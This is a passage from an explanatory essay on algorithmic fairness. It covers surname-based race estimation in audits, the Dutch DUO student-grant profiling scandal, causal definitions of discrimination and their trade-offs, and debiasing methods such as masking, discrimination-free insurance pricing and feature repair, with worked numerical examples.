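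This identifies the exact combination of facts for the auditor to question. But it doesn't show that the model would turn down a woman like Yahya, because the data include no such women. A larger dataset might well include some, and the explanation would then no longer count as a proxy for sex.

### When nobody has recorded race

Many companies don't know their customers' race, so auditors guess it. The most common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines surname and address:

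P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. One of them lives in an area that is home to one in 1,000 Black Americans and one in 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00040 and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006, so the chance that this person is Black is 0.00040/0.00046, or 87 percent. BIFSG, a later version of this method, also uses the first name. Both versions assume that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near each other.

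American regulators have relied on such guesses in lending cases, starting with a 2013 case against the car lender Ally. Critics doubted that the guesses could support large penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar methods.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) measures how much the guesses distort an audit, using the records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters state their own race. It assigns each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. It also guesses each voter's race with BIFSG and compares the audit results for guessed and stated race.

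Of the voters whom BIFSG labelled Black, 74 percent were Black, but it also labelled 32 percent of all Black voters white. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters.

| Group | Race as reported by voters | Expected gap from mislabelling alone | Race as guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

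Mislabelling alone makes gaps look smaller, because it puts many white voters with lower premiums in the group labelled Black and many Black voters with higher premiums in the group labelled white. But the estimated gap for Black voters was 29 percent too high. BIFSG is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, and premiums in those areas differ for other reasons too. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with guessed race. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the gaps with reported and guessed race differed by less than six cents after the same controls.

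The premiums in this study varied only by zip code, age and sex, so errors tied to location had an unusually strong effect. An audit of loans might have smaller errors, or errors in the opposite direction. Guessed race is particularly unsuitable for testing whether zip code is a proxy, since the guess already depends on where the person lives. A trusted body that holds demographic records could compare the groups more reliably, without giving the company anyone's details.

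### The Dutch student grant checks

Auditors did this in the Netherlands, where students who live away from their parents get a grant that is about €200 a month larger (DutchNews.nl, 2024). From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) gave each recipient a risk score to catch students who only claimed to have moved out. The score ranged from 0 to 180 and was based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. The rules were simple and drew on investigators' experience. Employees then went down the list in order of risk and chose by hand whom to check. Inspectors visited almost 27,000 students, and DUO accused almost 10,000 of fraud.

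In 2023 journalists reported that DUO's checks seemed to fall mainly on students with a migration background. They were involved in 98 percent of the court cases over reclaimed grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, and students won one case in four. Better evidence was hard to get without data on the students' origins. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had that data and supplied totals for groups of more than ten students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, used the totals to follow all 248,650 people receiving the grant in February 2014.

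| Stage | Share with a non-European background | Their chance of reaching this stage, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% | – |
| Rated high risk | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times |

Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong.

Type of education was a strong proxy for non-European background. At the lowest vocational levels, 63 percent of recipients had such a background, compared with 13 percent at universities. Distance from the parents' home was also a strong proxy. The share was more than 40 percent among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11 percent among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the disparity, because recipients over 25 were more likely to have a non-European background and the rules gave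 older students lower scores.

Most of the disparity arose after the scoring, so an audit of the three features alone would have missed it. Among students with high risk scores, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be chosen for a check. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual employees were prejudiced, though its remit did not include explaining the manual selection. The instructions may have contributed, since they excluded student housing from home visits and drew attention to students registered with relatives.

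The results for 2019 were less clear. By then most recipients were vocational students, because new university students no longer got the grant. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than others to get a high risk score (0.9 times as likely), partly because DUO classed many of them as "unknown" when it had no address for their parents. They were still 3.6 times as likely as others to be selected for a check.

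The data can't show whether these students misused the grant more often, as DUO might have argued in defence of its rules. DUO found more misuse among them, but it had also checked them far more, and its random samples were too small for a separate estimate of their misuse rate.

A private company could not have obtained these statistics. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a method that works without them. The method repeatedly splits the data into clusters of students with similar features and looks for one with an unusually high share of high risk scores. The cluster it found contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which matched the groups in the first audit. This is a modest success, because DUO had calculated the scores from those same features. The auditors still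 needed the national statistics to learn that the cluster was related to migration.

The education minister ended the risk profiling soon after the journalists' reports and told DUO to choose students at random. In March 2024 the minister and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination, and the government later announced €61 million in compensation. That October a Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, according to the timeline in *DUO CUB*. In November the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken European privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Random checks treat students equally, and enough of them would also show how common misuse is in each group.

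## Can causal models separate fair from unfair influence?

In 1973, the graduate schools of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Within individual departments the gap vanished, and some admitted women at slightly higher rates than men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, attribute the overall gap to the fact that women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

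An invented university with two departments reproduces the same totals:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department that admits 60% | 360 of 600 | 225 of 375 |
| Department that admits 20% | 80 of 400 | 125 of 625 |
| Whole university | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

A *causal diagram* uses arrows to show what affects what. The Berkeley diagram has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. Each variable depends on the variables that point to it and on causes outside the diagram.

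An *intervention*, written do(D = d), sets the variable D to the value d, removes the arrows into D and leaves the other arrows in place. Setting a variable differs from observing it. For example, applicants who chose mathematics may be better prepared for it than people assigned to it.

To find the direct effect of sex, we could imagine sending everyone to the mathematics department and changing only the sex stated on the form. This would change nothing at the invented university, so the whole nine-point gap comes through the choice of department.

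Whether that excuses the gap depends on how the gap arose. Admissions officers don't choose where people apply, and a mathematics department has not wronged a woman who prefers history. But teachers may have steered girls away from mathematics, or the university may have funded fewer places in subjects that women preferred. The admissions figures could be identical in all these cases. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that we can't distinguish the mechanisms behind a gap using statistical measures alone, even with unlimited data.

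### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, base two definitions of discrimination on such diagrams. The first treats every path of arrows from the protected trait to the prediction as a problem unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which is one that the trait influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If any path does not, the prediction shows *unresolved discrimination*. The invented university passes this test if department choice is a resolving variable and fails otherwise.

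The second definition is more permissive and accepts every path except those that run through a proxy. Here a proxy is any variable influenced by the trait that the analyst labels as one, typically something observable that correlates with the trait and shouldn't affect the prediction. A predictor R is free of *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy P to different values never changes the distribution of predictions:

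P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Suppose an employer uses a reference score, X, and labels a foreign-sounding name as a proxy, with P = 1 for people who have one. Group membership, A, affects both, and former managers also mark people down for their names:

X = aA + bP + other causes

The employer's predictor is R = mX + nP. If we set P to p and substitute for X, we get

R = (mb + n)p + m(aA + other causes)

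The name has no overall influence only if mb + n = 0, which makes the predictor R = m(X − bP). If a foreign-sounding name lowers references by five points, b is −5, and the employer should add five points to the references of people with such names. Deleting the name from the data would not work, because the reference score would still contain the penalty. Kilbertus and colleagues' method therefore needs the proxy as an input.

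The method also requires the causal effect of a foreign-sounding name, which can differ greatly from the average difference between people with and without such a name. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a minority, 80 percent of the minority have foreign-sounding names, and nobody else does. Such a name lowers an applicant's reference score by five points, and minority applicants also score ten points lower for other reasons, such as worse schooling. People with foreign-sounding names then score 13.3 points below everyone else on average. An employer that added 13.3 points to their scores would also be correcting for some of the difference in schooling, which the permissive definition doesn't require.

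Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no statistical test can always detect unresolved discrimination. They construct two sets of equations that produce exactly the same data and the same best predictor. In one, the trait affects the predictor only through a resolving variable, while in the other it also affects the predictor through another path. An analyst needs knowledge from outside the data to choose between them.

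### Five criteria applied to one job

Three other criteria are common in this literature.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. Formally, E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X], where D is the decision, X is everything observed about the person, and D(a′) is the decision they would have received as a member of group a′. D(a′) includes indirect effects, so it reflects any changes that group membership would have made to, for example, the person's schooling and test scores.

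*Path-specific fairness*, developed by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa, requires that a protected attribute not influence the prediction along causal paths that somebody has judged unfair, but allows its influence along other paths. For example, a university might accept the influence of race through academic preparation but reject its influence through access to test coaching.

*Interventional fairness*, from Salimi and colleagues, uses a list of *admissible* features that a decision may legitimately depend on. If we fix the admissible features, changing the trait must not change the distribution of predictions:

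P(R | do(A = a), do(admissible features = x)) = P(R | do(A = a′), do(admissible features = x))

Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, illustrates this with hiring for physically demanding jobs, where the score on a physical test is admissible. A simpler version of that case can be used to compare all five criteria. Suppose that women have taken two more years out of work than men on average, mostly to raise children, and that sex and time out both affect the test:

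years out = 2 (if a woman) + other causes

test score = 80 − 10 (if a woman) − 3 × years out + other causes

A woman might score 66 after two years out. According to these equations, if she had been a man and everything else about her had been the same, she would have taken no time out and scored 82. Being a woman therefore lowers her score by 16 points, ten directly and six through the years out.

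The employer treats the test as a resolving and admissible variable, and years out as a proxy. For path-specific fairness, it accepts only the ten-point effect on strength and rejects any influence through years out or direct use of sex. It considers four ways of scoring applicants.

| Criterion | Test score alone | Test + 3 points per year out | Test + 6 points for women | Test + 16 points for women |
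|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unresolved discrimination | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No proxy discrimination | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Path-specific fairness | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Interventional fairness | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No score passes every criterion. The unadjusted test score satisfies the two criteria that accept the test as a justification, but it penalises women for time spent raising children. Adding three points for each year out of work removes that penalty for everyone, including a man who stopped work to care for a parent. Adding six points for women removes the average penalty for women but does not help him, so it passes path-specific fairness but still counts as proxy discrimination.

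Counterfactual fairness requires adding the full 16 points, so the employer would rank the woman who scored 66 as if she had scored 82, even if the job involves lifting boxes that she can't lift. A score based only on something that sex doesn't affect, such as a forklift licence in this example, would pass all five tests, but the employer would learn nothing about strength from it.

Unresolved discrimination and interventional fairness aren't equivalent, although their rows in the table match. Unresolved discrimination depends on whether a forbidden path exists, while interventional fairness depends on the combined effect of the paths. A predictor can therefore satisfy interventional fairness when two forbidden influences cancel each other out.

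### Who decides which paths are acceptable?

If the employer also labelled years out as resolving, the second score would no longer show unresolved discrimination, even though nothing about the applicants would have changed. The data may help to show how much of a gap comes through years out, but people have to decide whether an employer may hold that time against someone. That decision depends on the kind of moral views about relevance on which Hellman, Eidelson and Roemer differ.

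Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, discusses the same choice in test design. If two groups differ in ability, this may explain some of the difference in their answers to a question. Suk treats ability as a resolving variable, so differences that come through it are acceptable. A direct path from group to answer is unfair, for example when one group finds the wording harder to understand. Suk stresses that treating a path as acceptable requires both substantive and moral justification.

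An institution can also choose a middle option between banning a path and accepting it fully. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes discriminatory paths from those with "weak" or "strong" business necessity. If the necessity is weak, a difference may pass along the path into the decision, but turning scores into yes or no must not amplify it. This limit would matter to the blind lender described at the start, whose cut-off amplified such a difference.

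*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) uses business necessity to connect two standard fairness measures that usually conflict. The resulting requirement is statistical parity, or equal average predictions across groups, if no causal path counts as necessary, and predictive parity if every path does. Between these extremes, the requirement depends on which paths the institution can justify.

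### Is sex a separate cause?

All these criteria require someone to imagine changing a person's sex or race. Some statisticians object that no experiment can make this change, a point they summarise as "no causation without manipulation". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a different objection, which would remain even if such an experiment were possible.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann focus on an assumption called *modularity*, under which we can change one arrow in a diagram without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley diagram, this means that we could break the link between sex and choice of department without changing what sex is. They think this is true only of physical sex features. Sex as a social position consists partly of the expectations and treatment that the diagram presents as its effects. If being a woman in 1973 partly meant being steered away from mathematics, then a woman who was not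 steered away from it would not have occupied the same social position.

*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) explains that *constitutive* relations of this kind define what a category is at a given moment, whereas causes act over time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of constitutive relations rather than causal ones. People could use such a diagram to argue about which treatment of women is wrong given what being a woman involves in their society, but not to calculate a direct effect. Hu's constitutive account of race, described earlier, is similar.

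One reply is to change something easier to manipulate than race itself. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish race from observable proxies such as names, which an experimenter can change. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) likewise note that researchers can sometimes change how a decision-maker perceives race, by altering the name on an application or hiding a person's appearance.

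This reply works fairly well for direct discrimination. If an employer rejects a résumé with one name and accepts the same résumé with another, we don't need a theory of race to know that the name made a difference, though Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute the usual interpretation of such experiments. The reply helps much less with long paths, such as the one from race through schooling to a test score. Changing the name on an application doesn't change the applicant's childhood, and counterfactual and path-specific fairness depend on comparisons in which the childhood might have been different too.

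Some comparisons are impossible even when everyone agrees on what sex is. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine a country where only women may take three months of parental leave. A company there gives bonuses only to men and refuses one to a woman who took this leave. An auditor who wants to change only her sex would need a man who took the same leave, and there can't be one. The auditor would find no counterexample, although the rule is blatantly discriminatory. Cooper and Bousdira instead call a decision fair if it has a valid explanation that doesn't mention a protected feature. The refusal is unfair by this definition because its only explanation is that she is a woman.

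### Policies that are worse on both goals

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more practical objection, which applies even if the diagram is perfect. They consider a college whose decision-makers all want more graduates but may place different weights on diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group)

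where λ is at least 0 and differs between decision-makers. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy with the same number of places is better according to all of them.

Their first theorem covers path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, and two criteria based on what would happen to applicants if admitted. One of those, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate, and again among people who would not. The theorem has four main conditions:

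- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within a group.
- The value of applicants varies smoothly, so no large set of them has exactly the same value.
- Every group can include applicants worth admitting.
- If a criterion compares people within categories, there are finitely many categories, and the groups overlap in them.

Under these conditions, for almost every possible population, every policy that satisfies one of the criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that exceptions exist but have probability zero, like a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

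The reason is that the college has too few cut-offs to adjust. A policy that isn't dominated must admit the best applicants in each group, so it consists of one cut-off per group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. The college can set them so that future graduates in both groups have equal chances of admission, but then it would be a coincidence if future dropouts did too. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the same argument applies to ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions.

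They also simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, to a college with places for half of them. Being in the target group lowered an applicant's educational opportunities by one standard deviation of their random variation. Fewer opportunities meant worse preparation and lower test scores, and preparation affected the chance of graduating. The college saw only race and test scores. For each criterion they tested, they found the policy meeting it that best served a decision-maker with λ = ¼. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

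The best permitted policy was a lottery that gave everyone a 50 percent chance of admission, both under counterfactual fairness and under path-specific fairness along the path from race through opportunities to test scores. A smaller example shows how inefficient a lottery can be. Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 150 places. Half of A's applicants have a 90 percent chance of graduating and half have a 50 percent chance. In group B, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. A lottery admits 50 people from B on average and produces 100 graduates. If the college instead took 90 of A's stronger applicants, all 50 of B's stronger applicants and 10 of B's weaker ones, it would admit 60 people from B and produce 125 graduates.

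A second theorem explains why the lottery arises. Suppose people with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. Fairness requires the applicant with the best chance of admission to have the same average chance across all the scores they might have had in the other group. Since nobody has a better chance, the average can be that high only if everyone with those scores has the same chance. Repeating the argument shows that all applicants must have the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could treat people of different ages differently but would still have to ignore their scores.

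The theorem doesn't apply if a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same known amount. The college could then use separate cut-offs that differ by that amount. In the hiring example, being a woman always lowered the score by exactly 16 points, so the employer could use separate cut-offs instead of a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare.

These results are a strong reason not to impose the criteria mechanically, but they depend on the college's goals and on what it is allowed to do. The better policies use a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid. The theorem also covers only two goals, graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks an unfair path wrongs an individual could accept fewer graduates in order to remove it.

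### Pricing each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, accept that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict when fairness is defined causally. They separately calculate how much accuracy is lost by removing each causal path, so that an institution can remove only the paths it considers worth removing.

Suppose men earn $10,000 more than women, $4,000 of it directly and $6,000 through occupation. Occupation also varies a lot among people of the same sex, and this variation adds 36 to the variance of pay, measured in thousands of dollars squared. If there are equal numbers of men and women, removing the direct path first adds 4 to a pay model's mean squared error, and removing occupation next adds 57. In the opposite order, occupation adds 45 and the direct path 16. Plečko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders:

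| Path removed | Reduction in the predicted pay gap | Average increase in squared error | Thousands of dollars of gap removed per unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $4,000 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Through occupation | $6,000 | 51 | 0.12 |

Removing occupation substantially reduces accuracy because it discards information about individuals along with the difference between the sexes. Using American census data from 2018, Plečko and Bareinboim similarly found that removing the indirect effect of sex on predicted salaries caused the largest loss of accuracy, while removing the direct effect reduced disparity the most relative to the accuracy lost.

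This makes the compromise visible but doesn't refute Nilforoshan and colleagues, because a policy that removes only some paths can still be dominated. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) responds more directly. It measures unfairness by the effects of decisions on people's lives, and this measure is compatible with a range of undominated admissions policies.

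### When nobody knows the diagram

Each example so far has come with its diagram, but real institutions have to draw their own, and the relevant experts may disagree. Researchers try to infer the arrows from data using *causal discovery* programs, which mostly check which variables remain related after accounting for others.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied three well-known programs to the same American census data on income:

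| Program | Paths from sex to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | One direct, and several through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours |
| GES | A direct path |
| FCI | None that it could fully orient |

The second program also found no path from race to salary. An auditor who used only that program might report that race doesn't affect pay, but the result shows only that one method found no path among the recorded variables. Those variables don't include inherited wealth, employer discrimination or unequal access to education. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, could establish a complete path to salary only from marital status.

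Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "causal card" to any such claim. The card would list the diagrams considered, the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion, and whether the conclusion is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. They don't treat every diagram as equally credible, since theory and evidence can rule some out. They also think an institution may need to act before the uncertainty is resolved, particularly if the possible harm is serious.

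Chikahara offers a method that requires less knowledge. It groups related features, such as all medical test results, and infers arrows between groups rather than between single features, which requires far fewer statistical tests. Some arrows will still have no clear direction, so the method lists the sets of features an analyst might have to adjust for under the possible diagrams. It then trains the model to reduce the largest unfairness found with any of these sets. In experiments on artificial and real data, the method balanced fairness and accuracy better than earlier methods.

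The guarantee still requires that no unrecorded factor affects two of the recorded features. That is doubtful in hiring, where family wealth, for instance, can affect both education and health. Before training starts, the employer also has to tell the program which features are admissible.

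## How can the leakage be removed?

An institution can reduce leakage without a full causal diagram by changing the features or the way it trains the model. These methods remove different amounts of inequality, as a small example shows.

Suppose a university predicts how well applicants will do, Y, from a test score, X. Half of them belong to an advantaged group (Z = 1) and half to a disadvantaged one (Z = 0):

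X = Z + u

Y = X + 2Z + noise

Here u is the variation in test scores within each group, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75. The advantaged group scores one point higher on the test and does three points better at university. The higher test score accounts for one of those three points, and things the university doesn't record, such as family support, account for the other two.

| Method | Prediction | Gap between groups | Added error | When the university needs Z |
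|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use Z openly | X + 2Z | 3 | 0 | Training and decision |
| Leave Z out (blind model) | 0.75 + 1.5X | 1.5 | 0.75 | Never |
| Train with Z, then give everyone the average Z | 1 + X | 1 | 1 | Training only |
| Replace X by its distance from the group's average | 1.5 + (X − Z) | 0 | 2.25 | Training and decision |
| Drop X as well as Z | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | Only to learn that X and Z are related |

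The added error is the increase in mean squared error compared with using Z openly. Dropping X removes the gap but gives every applicant the same prediction.

### Why the blind model gives the test too much weight

The blind model multiplies the test score by 1.5, although a point on the test is worth only one point of performance within either group. To see where the extra half comes from, fit a line that predicts Z from X:

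Z = a + αX + v, where α = Cov(X, Z) / Var(X)

A trait that half the population has, coded 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25. The covariance of X and Z is therefore 0.25, and the variance of X is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so α is 0.25. The remainder, v, is uncorrelated with X. Now write the true relationship as Y = βX + γZ + noise and substitute for Z:

Y = γa + (β + γα)X + (noise + γv)

A regression without Z gives X the weight β + γα, which is 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. Economists call the extra term, γα, *omitted-variable bias*. The formula used earlier to test credit scores for proxies is a special case. The bias disappears only if the trait doesn't help predict the outcome once we know X (γ = 0) or X is unrelated to the trait (α = 0).

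Of the blind model's gap of 1.5, one point is the difference in test scores and half a point arises because X acts as a proxy for Z. If scores varied less within each group, X would predict the trait better and the second part would grow. With a within-group variance of 0.25 instead of 0.75, the blind model's weight and gap would both be 2.

### Training with the trait, then hiding it

Including Z during training gives X its proper weight of 1. To make predictions, the university then enters 0.5, the average value of Z, for everyone. Applicants with the same test score get the same prediction, and nobody has to state their group.

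Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for features such as zip codes and credit scores. They illustrated it with data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers, and argued that it eliminates proxy effects while predicting better than a model that leaves out the contentious features. Prince and Schwarcz list a similar possible remedy for proxy discrimination, which is to require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

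The method stops X from acting as a proxy for Z, but it keeps the one-point difference in X. If worse schools caused that difference, the prediction still includes their full effect.

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) tested the method on New York City court records from 2008 to 2013. The sample covered 264,379 cases in which a judge released a Black or white man before trial. The models predicted whether he would miss a court date, using his age, current charges, past convictions, past missed dates and the average income of the county where police arrested him. Every one of these features was correlated with race, so a rule against correlated features would have excluded them all.

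They also tried training on white defendants alone and applying the resulting weights to everyone, as the Federal Reserve did with credit scores. The table shows what share of those released would be Black men if a court released the lowest-risk 50, 70 or 90 percent of defendants. Black men made up 76 percent of the whole sample.

| Model | 50% released | 70% released | 90% released |
|---|---|---|---|
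| Uses race openly | 63.6% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| Trained with race, then averaged | 70.4% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 71.8% | 74.5% |

Leaving race out made a much bigger difference than removing the remaining proxy effects. Still, Yang and Dobbie estimate that if half of all defendants were released, averaging would have freed about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years than the blind model. Both of their methods were generally slightly worse at predicting missed court dates.

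Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the features themselves. Released Black defendants had an average of 2.3 past misdemeanour convictions, compared with 1.1 for white defendants. Yang and Dobbie define an unwarranted gap as one that comes from race directly or by proxy, so they don't consider the remaining gap unwarranted. They acknowledge that biased policing may have inflated Black defendants' records, and know of no systematic way to correct for it. On Hellman's account of compounding injustice, a court that relied on such records could still be making an earlier wrong worse.

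The records also leave out defendants whom judges detained, which is another case of the selective labels problem. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) address this by using the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York. They remove racial differences in the features among people who would behave the same way if released. They report that this eliminates discrimination by their definition and makes predictions more accurate.

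### Train, then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, extended the idea to yes/no decisions with a method called "train then mask". The method trains a model on all the features, treats everyone as a member of the same group, and then moves the cut-off to where accuracy is highest.

They compared this with other methods on three datasets. These are the results for a linear model that predicts which people in the American census data earn over $50,000:

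| Method | Accuracy | Women rated high earners | Men rated high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use sex openly | 82.5% | 7.8% | 24.8% |
| Leave sex out | 82.4% | 8.0% | 24.3% |
| Train, then mask | 82.3% | 9.6% | 18.8% |
| Relabel past cases to even out the groups | 80.7% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Masking cut the gap from 16 to 9 percentage points, but mostly by rating fewer men as high earners. Compared with leaving the trait out, it also reduced the gap between age groups in German credit data from 23 to 19 points and the gap between races in reoffending data from 22 to 20.

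Ghili and colleagues detect proxying by checking whether a model ranks two people from the same group differently than the most accurate model does. In the income data, the linear model without sex reversed 1.6 percent of same-group pairs, and masking reduced this to zero. With a neural network, masking reduced the share only from 8.3 to 5.8 percent. A neural network can weigh a feature differently for women and men, so treating everyone as a woman applies the women's weights to men too.

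Relabelling evens out the groups more than masking does, which isn't always an improvement. Ghili and colleagues imagine a college that admits three of four applicants from group A and two of four from group B. Group A's rate is higher because its test scores are higher, even though the college discriminates against it, rejecting an applicant from A with a score of 1400 and six activities but accepting an otherwise identical applicant from B. Relabelling to equalise admission rates would push A's rate down or B's up. Masking would remove the penalty against A and widen A's lead.

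Masking can correct an error or create one, depending on what the trait's own weight represents. In the university example, the two points attached to Z might come from lecturers who favour the advantaged group when grading, in which case masking removes exactly that favouritism. But if the two points reflect real performance, the masked prediction is one point too high for disadvantaged applicants and one point too low for advantaged ones.

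Masking can't remove label bias attached to a feature, such as an extra penalty for graduates of a women's college, because the bias becomes part of the feature's weight.

The method is also least reliable when the other features predict the trait almost perfectly, because it is then hard for a regression to separate the trait's effect from theirs. If the other features explain 99 percent of the variation in the trait, estimating its weight equally precisely takes 100 times as much data as it would if they were unrelated to it. A more flexible program may not use the trait column at all, in which case masking the column doesn't change the predictions.

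### Discrimination-free insurance prices

In 2022, Lindholm and colleagues proposed a version of this method for insurance that doesn't assume a linear model. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) compares the price it produces with two others. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with features x and trait d.

- The *best-estimate price* is μ(x, d), which uses the trait openly.
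- The *unawareness price* is Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over the values of d. This is what a blind model charges. The second factor is a guess at the customer's trait from the other features.
- The *discrimination-free price* is Σ μ(x, d) × P\*(d). The weights P\*(d) are the same for every customer and usually equal each group's share of all customers.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers are women and half of all customers drive sports cars. Men drive 80 percent of the sports cars and 20 percent of the other cars.

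| | Expected claims, women | Expected claims, men | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | $400 | $600 | $560 | $500 |
| Other car | $200 | $400 | $240 | $300 |

A sports car adds $200 to the expected claims of a driver of either sex, but the blind insurer charges sports car drivers $320 extra because it treats the car partly as a sign that the driver is a man. Under the discrimination-free price, the surcharge is $200. Men still pay $120 more than women on average, since more of them drive sports cars, compared with $192 more under the unawareness price.

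If the trait does not help the insurer predict claims once the other features are known, the two prices are the same. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes such a case as free of discrimination.

The insurer needs the trait to estimate μ but not to quote a price. It must estimate μ for every combination of features and trait, including combinations it has rarely insured. Total premiums can also fall short of total claims. For instance, if sex affected claims only among sports car drivers, the price for a sports car would be $500 while the average cost was $560. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that an insurer can choose different weights to make its prices unbiased overall.

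*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a newer alternative, which adjusts the probabilities used for pricing so that the price is insensitive to the trait. In its example, the riskiest customers, including women, would pay more than the best-estimate (most accurate) price for either sex.

### Repairing the features

Another approach removes the difference between groups from the features. In 2015, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed a repair method that finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the one at that rank in a common distribution. With two groups, a simple choice is halfway between their values at that rank. In the earlier example, the best applicants from well-funded and poorly funded schools scored 90 and 76, so both would get 83. Ranking people within their own group resembles Roemer's ranking of people within types.

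In the university example, repair has the same effect as replacing X with its distance from the group's average. It reduces the gap to zero and keeps the differences within each group. An institution can also repair a feature partially. Moving every test score halfway to its repaired value would reduce the blind model's gap from 1.5 to about 0.7.

The university has to know each applicant's group when it decides, because it needs to work out their rank within that group. Two applicants who both score 1 on the test then get different predictions, 2.5 for the one from the disadvantaged group and 1.5 for the one from the advantaged group. These predictions are right if the test understates the disadvantaged group's ability by a point and lecturers' favouritism explains the rest of the gap. But if the outcomes are accurate, the disadvantaged applicant can expect a result of 1 and the advantaged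 applicant a result of 3, so the repaired predictions put them in the wrong order. Repair therefore fits the "we're all equal" worldview, while masking takes the differences recorded in the features as given.

Repairing features one at a time can also leave the trait fully predictable. Suppose two yes/no features are each "yes" for half of both groups. In group A the two answers always match, and in group B they always differ. Neither feature alone helps predict group, so repairing each one separately changes nothing, but the two together identify everyone's group.

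### Representations that hide the trait

To deal with combinations, researchers have trained models to rewrite all the features at once. Zemel and colleagues introduced an influential version in 2013, called *learning fair representations*. It describes each person by how closely they match a small set of typical profiles, known as prototypes. Training balances three goals:

- Both groups should match each prototype equally often.
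- The prototypes should preserve as much of the original data as possible.
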